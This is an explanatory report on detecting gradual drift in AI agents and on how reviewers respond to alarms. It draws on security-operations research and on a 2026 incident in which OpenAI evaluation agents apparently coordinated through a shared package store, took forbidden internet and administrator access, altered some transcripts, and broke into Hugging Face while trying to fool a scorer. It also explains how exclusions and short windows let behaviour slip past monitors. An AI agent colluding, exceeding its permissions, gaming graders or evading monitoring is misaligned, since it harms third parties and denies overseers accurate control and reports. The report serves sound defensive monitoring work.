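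The benchmark is more useful as an example of how to build such tests than as a test of slow drift. Its sessions have only 3 to 11 steps, and the attack nearly always arrives at the second or third. One model wrote all the sessions, and it often reused the same fictional people and companies within a category. Looking up those names, without reading what the agent did, separates attacked sessions from the rest with 86% accuracy. Alarms that reviewers have investigated and found harmless are a better source of hard negatives, because they come from the operator's own agents. The operator can use the older alarms to improve the score and keep the newer ones for testing the threshold.

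## Alert fatigue and what reduces it

The budget calculation assumes that reviewers give every alarm the same care. People who see mostly false alarms may leave some uninvestigated, judge the rest less well, or silence the rule that triggers them. Most of the evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers and networks for intrusions.

### From first triage to escalation

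In these centres, security tools raise an alert when activity matches a rule, such as repeated failed logins. A central system collects the alerts with other logs and combines some of them into alarms. Ndichu and colleagues describe three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 decides whether to close an alarm or escalate it, tier 2 investigates the escalated ones, and tier 3 does forensic work and looks for threats that raised no alarm. An alarm that tier 1 closes usually gets no further review, so closing one by mistake can let an attack continue.

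Judging an alert depends heavily on knowing what is normal for the organisation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres. One team had investigated a flood of unusual network traffic before learning that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. Analysts who monitor outside customers tend to escalate too many alerts because they fear the consequences of missing something.

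Escalating an alarm doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 2013, a new detection system at the retailer Target flagged malware that was stealing customers' card data. Target's centre in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action.

### Measuring fatigue

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three quantities: the share of alerts that get no decision, the false-positive rate, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue begins when any of these exceeds a limit the centre sets. The false-positive rate is better treated as a cause, since it can be high while analysts still work carefully. A more useful third symptom is the number of rules that staff switch off or narrow to reduce the number of alerts.

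The fall in accuracy is the least documented of these. Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports as evidence that judgement declines under a stream of false alarms. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) measures accuracy, but not its decline. In that study, 12 employees of a working security operations centre judged which real alarms from the centre indicated a true security problem. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification. This suggests that a reviewer's written reason for closing an alarm may be a poor guide for the next person who reads it.

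### Where "99% false positives" comes from

The figure of 99% false positives comes from one lead analyst's impression rather than a count. The analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. One respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

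Most of these "false positives" were what one interviewee called benign triggers, in which the rule works as designed but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a drop table, a type of folding side table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack would set it off too.

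This distinction may explain why the people interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not consider false positives a major problem. Someone who counts only malfunctioning rules will report far fewer false alarms than someone who counts every alarm that led nowhere. The study also found that managers and analysts disagreed about how their own centres worked.

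### Counts from a working centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. They classified the 14.4 million from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause of the alert | Share |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
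| Unknown | 24% |

The centre handled 45% of these alerts automatically, mostly by blocking the sender. That left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked every day, each would have one alert every 19 seconds of an eight-hour shift, which is too many to investigate individually. Automatic handling also reduced accuracy, since nearly two-fifths of the alerts it dealt with were benign triggers.

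Between 2018 and 2022, network alerts missed four of 11 successful attacks, which users or other parties discovered instead. Staffing also affected the delay in discovering attacks. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the centre discovered most attacks in the daytime, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a server at 03:42 and set off the first alert two minutes later, but an analyst did not block access until 07:11, after about 1,100 more alerts.

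These counts measure workload but not how it affects anyone's judgement. They cover only network alerts from one research centre with an unusually open network.

### What vendors' surveys add

The most quoted figures on how alert fatigue affects staff come from surveys. Security Magazine reports that 62% of respondents to a 2022 industry survey said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. According to Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams*, a survey by the security vendor Vectra found that false positives were causing burnout and letting real threats through. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives a burnout figure of 71%.

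Surveys of security staff are evidence that many are unhappy with their tools. They don't show how much of this is due to false alarms rather than night shifts, understaffing or pay, because nobody varied the number of false alarms and compared the results. Vendors that sell products promising fewer alarms also have an interest in what the surveys find.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI-based alert screening from 2015 to 2026 and graded each by where its evidence came from. Only a small subset included trials in working centres. For methods that combine alerts into a single account of an attack, nearly all the evidence came from public benchmarks or simulations.

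### Exclusions that nobody removes

Staff can quieten a noisy rule by adding an exclusion, which lists circumstances in which the rule raises no alert. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. They compared successive versions of each rule to see whether its exclusions had grown or shrunk.

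Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The median rule was 16 months old when it gained an exclusion, so exclusions were not limited to the early tuning of new rules.

One rule flags programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies, as ransomware does just before it encrypts a disk. Legitimate backup software also loads it, so in October 2022 the maintainers excluded every program in the standard Program Files folders and asked users in a note to replace this with the specific programs they run. The general exclusion was still there three and a half years later. For anyone who had copied the rule without reading the note, it would not flag ransomware running from those folders.

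Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt people to review it. About three-quarters of the removals came within a year, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it. They also found that maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when no other rule covered the same kind of attack. Only 71 exclusions were of this type, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

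SigmaHQ is a shared library of detection rules, not a working security operations centre, and its maintainers respond to complaints from many environments at once. A team that maintains rules for one organisation might prune more carefully, or it might prune less because fewer people can see what it has excluded.

### How exclusions hide slow drift

Each exclusion expands what counts as normal. If reviewers write exclusions in response to the first alarms about a drifting agent, they remove the evidence a cumulative detector needs.

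The earlier CUSUM detects a rise in flagged sessions from 2% to 6% after about 147 sessions. If reviewers judge the first few alarms harmless and exclude the patterns behind them, and this hides three-quarters of the extra flags, the visible rate rises only to 3%. At that rate the sum falls by about 0.007 per session on average, so an alarm depends on a chance cluster of flags, even though the agent's behaviour has changed as much as before.

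A series of human decisions can shift the baseline much as a rolling baseline does, even when each decision is reasonable. An agent might save a customer list first to a temporary folder, then to a shared folder, and later to an outside storage service. A reviewer who compares each step only with the last permitted one may approve all three.

An operator can avoid much of the problem by applying exclusions only to alarms. An excluded session then opens no case for a reviewer, but it stays in the stream and the operator still counts it. If an exclusion normally covers five sessions a week and the number climbs to ten, a CUSUM on that count can detect the rise.

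Dhananjeyan and U recommend giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, and checking how broad it is before accepting it. For old exclusions, they suggest first reviewing the broad ones that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy, which made up 12% of the file-path entries they examined. Counting exclusions of every breadth, 64% of the entries could be satisfied just by choosing the right file name or location. AI agents choose file names too, so an exclusion for any file with "test" in its name, for example, would let an agent easily avoid an alarm, whether or not it intended to.

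A different approach is to write more specific rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) explains how to design network rules that produce less noise, and repeats a criticism of automated filtering as an "end of pipe" solution that does nothing to reduce the number of alerts generated.

### Risk-based alerting

Risk-based alerting adds up the risk from alerts about the same machine or user and triggers a review when the total is high. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may not deserve attention separately, but on one computer in one day they could mean that malware is stealing data. This is close to running a CUSUM for each agent, except that most versions add up alerts only within a fixed window.

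Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ran what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of risk-based alerting. Adopters had reported large gains, including an 80% cut in alerts, but only from their own deployments. Uetz and colleagues scored every alert in eight datasets on its severity, the number of alerts close to it in time, the variety of rules that had fired, how rare that type of alert was, and how irregular its timing was. For each dataset, they combined the five scores using weights tuned on the other seven.

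The combined score separated attack alerts from harmless ones with an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone. Variety was the best single property, at 0.87. The next table shows what analysts would find if they could review only the top tenth of alerts in the two datasets with the lowest share of attacks.

| Dataset | Attack alerts | Found with the combined score | Found with severity alone |
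|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS (Suricata) | 44 of 9,186 | 43 | about 29 |
| DEDALE (Sigma) | 51 of 1,819 | 50 | about 8 |

These results depend on later alerts because the window was centred on each alert, so an analyst would have to wait half a window for the score. With past alerts only, the average AUROC fell to 0.75, barely better than severity. On DEDALE, which covers 27 days and an attack spread over eight of them, it fell from 1.00 to 0.60. Waiting half an hour or even half a day may be acceptable for drift that takes weeks, but not for an agent about to delete a database.

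No window in the evaluation was longer than a day, partly because most of the datasets were shorter than a week. Suppose an agent normally sets off one minor alert every ten days, then starts setting off one every three days. At the new rate, a rule that requires three alerts in a day would fire on only about one day in 200. A CUSUM that adds 1.20 for each alert and subtracts 0.23 for each day, with a threshold of 4.5, would detect the change after about 24 days on average. If alerts arrive independently, it would raise a false alarm about once in three years. To detect slow drift, the operator therefore needs to carry the risk total forward for weeks.

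For example, about a month before the November 2021 break-in at the supercomputing centre, the attacker scanned at least 175 of the centre's machines on five separate days. Each scan raised one alert, and no daily total would have stood out.

Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the window length can leave longer gaps between steps. They didn't test the method with analysts, so its effect on fatigue is only inferred from the better ranking. Only one of the eight datasets contained ordinary activity from a real company.

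### Grouping related alarms

Grouping turns many alerts about one event into one item for review. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring tool combined all the scanning alerts from one sender into a summary, which could cover 200 target machines. The summary left out the list of targets, so Yang and colleagues could identify the targeted machine in only 52% of alerts. When they recovered the missing targets from raw connection logs, the number of known targets rose from about 18,000 to 69,000. The centre keeps those logs for only two years, so they could not do the same for an older attack.

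As explained earlier, grouping helps a drift detector handle users' retries. But if each group counts as one regardless of size, an agent whose groups grow from two suspicious steps to 20 will show no change. The operator should store the number, time and target of the original alerts with each group, and track group size as a separate stream.

### Triage by language models

A language model can investigate an alert by searching the logs and then close or escalate it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising this work on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. All five used GPT-4.1, and each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The simplest approach, which made a few searches and decided in one pass, did best.

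Models wrongly dismissed many attack alerts because their searches returned nothing. One approach, which chose each new search based on the last result, dismissed 30% of attack alerts when at least one search found records, but 99% when none did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking a model to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it corrected. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

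Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that divides the work among three models. The first gathers evidence and proposes a decision, the second challenges that decision without seeing the first one's reasoning, and the third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. The system closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has done a sufficiently complete search. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. About 12 of the alerts it sent were harmless, which is 1.2% of all harmless alerts. At the supercomputing centre, the same rate would leave analysts with roughly 160 harmless alerts a day instead of thousands.

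The figure may not hold elsewhere. The designers based their design on failures on the same alerts they used for the comparison. Those alerts came from four days of one simulated attack, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts involved scanning websites for hidden pages or known weaknesses. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so newer ones may do better with the simple approaches. But the division of work seems to matter more than model size, since Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, performed almost as well in the new system.

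Slow drift would be harder to triage, because a CUSUM alarm may not trace back to any single suspicious session. A triage model that examines only the latest session is likely to find nothing and close the case. It should receive the scores since the CUSUM was last at zero, examples from before then for comparison, and an instruction not to close a case just because it found nothing.

### Severity tiers

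Reviewing the most serious alerts first takes almost no extra effort, and many centres probably do it already. It worked well on some of Uetz and colleagues' datasets but performed at or near chance on three of the eight. Ndichu and colleagues list skimming by severity among the habits of overloaded analysts, and warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. This is a clear weakness for detecting gradual drift, whose early steps are minor by definition. Reserving part of the review capacity for accumulated low-severity alerts reduces this weakness.

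Srikumar and Nguyen recommend setting monitoring tiers by what an agent can do. An agent that checks loan applications deserves closer monitoring than one that summarises meetings. They also recommend running a check that uses little computation on everything, and more intensive analysis only on what it flags. Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% this way. This saves computation but not reviewers' time, and the first check can discard weak evidence before the CUSUM adds it up. The operator should therefore feed the first check's scores into the CUSUM for every session, including those it doesn't flag.

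### Reviewing AI agents

None of these studies tested people who review alarms about AI agents. Exclusions will probably accumulate in agent monitoring too, because the incentives are the same. Adding an exclusion solves an immediate problem, and nobody is responsible for removing it later. Harmless actions should also trigger alarms, since agents often have good reasons to delete files, retry failed commands or write to outside addresses.

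The effects of alert volume may not carry over to monitoring AI agents. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents, described earlier, raised six or seven moderate alerts a day, while the supercomputing centre had about 1,500 for each analyst. Reviewers who see only a handful of alerts have time to read them. They may still grow careless if almost all are false, but the security studies offer little evidence about that situation. Judging each alert can also be harder. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of an agent that handles new bank customers, where the reviewer needs knowledge of banking as well as skill at triage to decide whether a flagged decision was defensible or discriminatory.

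When risk-based alerting is applied to agents, the operator must also choose what to keep a risk total for. A computer or user account persists, but an agent may exist for only one session and share its memory with a hundred copies. If the operator keeps a separate total for each session, the evidence disappears when the session ends. A total for each model version would last, but one drifting agent would be lost among the healthy ones. A reasonable start is to keep totals for both the shared memory and the individual agent's account, within the same alert budget.

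An operator can measure fatigue directly by planting known bad cases among the real alarms and recording how many the reviewers catch. Small teams will detect only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% in quiet periods to 80% in busy ones, the operator needs about 200 planted cases in each. At one planted case per working day, that takes more than a year and a half. Detecting a fall to 60% would need only about 30 in each, which takes 12 weeks.

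## Acting on an alarm: procedure and the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

After an alarm, a reviewer has to find out what changed and then decide what to do about the agent. The order matters because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence. OpenAI faced such decisions several times in the summer of 2026, when its agents began to coordinate during tests and then broke into another company's systems.

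### From the alarm to the restart

Before any repair, the reviewer should first copy the logs and the agent's memory, prompt and model version to storage that the agent can't reach, because restarting or rebuilding a system can erase records of recent activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows how useful a full record can be. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, had a log of more than 17,000 events from an intrusion. It used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own machines, and advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

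The next task is to estimate when the change began. With a CUSUM, the estimate is the step after the sum was last zero, which was correct in the ten-step example. With an e-detector, the estimate is the step at which the betting game with the largest winnings started. In the same example, that was step 3, two steps too early.

Neither method is usually that accurate. For a sudden jump and a CUSUM with a matching allowance, the average error in steps is roughly 3 divided by the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. That is 3 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and 48 steps for a quarter of one. With hourly scores, the estimated date of the smaller shift is typically off by about two days in either direction. For gradual drift, the reviewer should start reading well before the estimated date.

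The reviewer then compares the date with the log of model updates, new tools and other known changes. A match in time is weak evidence if such changes are frequent. If the operator makes five a week, about three-quarters of windows covering one day either side of the estimated date will contain a logged change by chance. A better test is to undo the change in a copy of the agent and repeat the same tasks. If the scores return to normal, the change probably explains the alarm.

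If no logged change explains the alarm, the reviewer needs a second kind of evidence. In the earlier example with one false alarm a week, about 9% of alarms were real. Suppose a separate check finds 70% of drifting agents and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If that check also flags the agent, the probability of real drift rises to 57%. For suspected deception, the check could compare the agent's reports with outside records, and for suspected coordination, it could examine the messages between agents. A second score that reacts to the same tool outage as the first would add very little evidence.

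The response should be in proportion to this evidence and, where possible, reversible. At a 9% probability, pausing an agent is worthwhile only if the harm prevented is at least 11 times the loss caused by the pause. At 57%, the harm needs to be only about 1.7 times that loss. Less disruptive measures make sense at lower probabilities.

| Evidence | Response | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm alone | Hold deletions, payments and outside messages for approval | Release the held actions |
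| An alarm, no logged cause and a second kind of evidence | Pause the agent and suspend its credentials, but keep its memory | Resume from the saved state |
| A confirmed breach of a security boundary | Stop every agent that uses the affected service and warn outsiders at risk | Restart agents in small groups after a review |

Deleting the agent or its memory is a poor first response, because it can't be undone and removes evidence.

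Finally, the operator restarts the detector from zero, keeping the old baseline unless a reviewer has approved the new behaviour. The restart also tests the alarm again with little extra effort. With an ARL of 4,800 hours, a healthy agent has only about a 3% chance of triggering another alarm within a week, while an agent whose scores have shifted by half a standard deviation has a more than 90% chance. A quick second alarm is therefore strong evidence that the change is real and has lasted, but it doesn't show whether the cause is harmful.

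### Signals and responses at OpenAI

The incident began in OpenAI's training and testing systems. OpenAI had intended most of the agents to work alone, and many to have no internet access. However, the agents shared an internal store of software packages, and some began using it to leave notes for one another. The later events took place during testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities.

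The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to the package store, the first known case | None at the time |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | None at the time |
| Around May 26 | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The use of the store continues |
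| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to an evaluation whose agents are using a message board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and an alert leads responders to unauthorised administrator access | OpenAI takes the store offline, revokes credentials and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | No new signal | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
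| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board | None at the time |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and discloses it on July 16 |
| July 19 | A security tool reports unusual activity linked to the package store | Responders begin stopping evaluation runs |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and links the two incidents |

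METR and Redwood Research found that more than 50 agents joined the new board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board by the end of July 13 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The July 5 response stopped one form of access, but the behaviour continued. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the store also cleared the message board as a side effect. OpenAI had preserved the old storage and the evidence in it. But the security team had not understood the significance of the board, and agents created another one the day after evaluations resumed. A detector watching the rebuilt store would have been especially useful then, because the first few writes would have shown that the repair had failed.

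In the July 20 investigation, matches between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's findings were much stronger evidence of a connection than the timing alone. OpenAI's first alert had not pointed to Hugging Face, and on July 17 OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. Once responders found the credentials, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account that OpenAI's agents had used for storage.

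OpenAI's later response was broad but partly reversible. It blocked ExploitGym, and by July 23 it had shut down almost all work with the family of research models responsible for most of the activity. It found and stopped one remaining version on July 29. OpenAI moved the models to restricted storage rather than deleting them.

### Slow detection and slow response

At most two weeks passed between the first note and the internal team's observation in late May. OpenAI took the store offline another 40 days later, after an outage. A faster statistical test could have shortened the first delay but probably not the second, because someone at the company already knew about the activity.

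The June 27 alert came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access, and responders correctly identified the message board. The evaluation nevertheless continued, and eight days passed before the shutdown. The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the board or understand what communication between the agents implied, even though other staff had seen the board twice.

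The new board was a clearer case of failed detection. It operated for 11 days before the July 19 alert, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during that time. Responders began stopping runs about five and a half hours after the alert and found the link to Hugging Face the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. The dates support both criticisms. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

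OpenAI has not explained why on-call staff let the evaluation continue on June 27. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Suspicious network activity may have seemed normal to staff in a test of hacking ability. If so, they were comparing it with the wrong baseline, because the evaluation permitted attacks on assigned targets but not on OpenAI's own systems.

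Commercial pressure may also have influenced the June 27 decision. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which republishes a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned executives that new models lacked appropriate monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep releases on schedule. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The article doesn't establish that these emails influenced the decision.

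OpenAI's new procedure covers response as well as detection. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. The company is also building an automatic stop for evaluations in case nobody answers. It plans to define in advance which signals require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can decide to pause work. These rules would make a repeat of June 27 less likely, because staff would have to escalate a confirmed message board even if nobody had yet found any damage.

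OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its retrospective reviews' ability to recognise these kinds of behaviour after the incident, so the test isn't the same as facing a new problem. An earlier page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and the June 27 alert, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

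### Would a simple count have moved earlier?

It probably would have, although this is an inference made with hindsight. The public accounts give no hourly or daily counts of agents' writes to the package store in May and June, so nobody outside OpenAI can run a detector on them.

Suppose agents normally made one unexplained write to the store every ten days, and the operator wanted to detect an increase to one a day. A CUSUM of daily counts would add ln 10, or 2.3, for each write and subtract 0.9 for each day. With a threshold of 4.5, three writes within two days would raise an alarm. If ordinary writes were independent, false alarms would occur roughly once in two years. Neither the single file on April 20 nor the first note on May 12 would have been enough to raise an alarm. But other agents began finding and leaving notes on May 13, so an alarm in mid-May is plausible.

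In April, an operator wouldn't have known to watch this stream in particular. To monitor 100 possible streams at the same overall false-alarm rate, the operator would have had to raise each threshold by about ln 100, or 4.6. Two more writes would make up that difference, so the argument still holds with many streams, provided someone had included writes to shared services among the 100.

Deciding which writes to count is a more serious difficulty. Ordinary package requests also leave entries in the store, so the normal count could be far higher than in this example. But by July the abnormal activity was also very large. The part of the store that contained the main board held about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it, and on METR's initial inspection, fewer than 5% of the entries outside the board looked like ordinary use. A detector would probably not have needed a CUSUM by then, because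 a fixed hourly limit would also have worked.

OpenAI's review of an earlier training run is some evidence against relying on a simple count of unauthorised messages. The overall rate of these messages stayed fairly constant during the run, while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. A total count would not have shown this rise, and an operator who calibrated on the run would have treated the messages as normal. A separate count of the more serious cases would have been more useful in this run.

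Adjusting for task difficulty could also have hidden the problem. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If the operator had used these runs to estimate the normal number of writes for difficult tasks, the adjustment would have removed much of the signal. The expected number of unauthorised messages should be zero however hard the task is.

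The choice of stream therefore mattered more than whether the test was a CUSUM. Different tests might have needed one or two more writes, or a few more hours, to raise an alarm. Escalation mattered at least as much as the choice of stream, because responders could have reacted to an alarm in mid-May as they did on June 27, when they already knew about a message board and let the evaluation continue.

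### Limits of the investigation

METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Almost all of their evidence came from July 7 to 13, so it is much better evidence about how the agents organised the attack than about why staff missed or dismissed earlier signals. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators state that, apart from the exceptions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

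The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents sometimes made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators saw no specific case of lying but were not confident that they would have detected one.

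The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board from July 7 to 13. Agents had altered parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that they were searching for answers to the evaluation tasks. METR and Redwood conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had a way to produce the required answers but expected the scorer to reject them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. Operators need to know the motive to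 correct the training, but they can pause agents that have left their assigned environment without knowing it.

### How far to trust a follow-up review

A reviewer with the complete log can still miss sabotage. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, using ten new AI safety experiments. A human researcher carried out each one honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Some of the sabotage was subtle, such as training a model in a way that made a real effect disappear.

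The 25 human auditors had 90 minutes of working time for each transcript. They could use AI assistants and run new experiments, and they knew that half of the transcripts contained sabotage. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing. They fully identified the planted problem in 17% of opportunities and missed it completely in 74%.

The best AI auditors had higher scores, even though they couldn't run experiments.

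| Auditor | AUROC | Planted problems fully identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI assistance | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Between the human and Astra scores | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |

The differences between the best models and the humans are uncertain because there were only ten experiments. Using several auditors helped because they often noticed different problems. With half credit for partial answers, the average human score rose from 22% for one audit to 34% for the best answers from two. But 13 of the 33 planted problems were not fully identified by any human or AI model.

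These error rates make a single review weak evidence. At one threshold, the human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged transcripts and 31% of honest ones. For the earlier alarm, which had a 9% chance of being real, a suspicious verdict from a review of that quality would raise the chance to only about 14%, and a clean verdict would lower it to about 6%. A clean verdict should therefore not be enough to lift restrictions on an agent.

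Time pressure would probably make such a review even less useful. After 30 minutes, the auditors' AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This supports OpenAI's policy of pausing the activity if a severe alert isn't cleared within 30 minutes.

Investigators should keep looking after they find one problem. In one transcript, four of five auditors fully identified one major act of sabotage and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major acts. The saboteur could also partly predict which attacks would be hard to find. No human or AI auditor identified any part of the two attacks that the saboteur rated hardest to catch.

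The results may not carry over directly to agent logs. One expert created all the sabotage and knew the honest results in advance, which made it easier to plan a convincing false conclusion. The auditors saw each transcript on its own, but a reviewer responding to a drift alarm also has an estimated date for the change and months of earlier behaviour for comparison. Some misbehaviour is also much easier to recognise. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the activity was outside their task, so a reviewer reading it would have had much clearer evidence than the auditors did.
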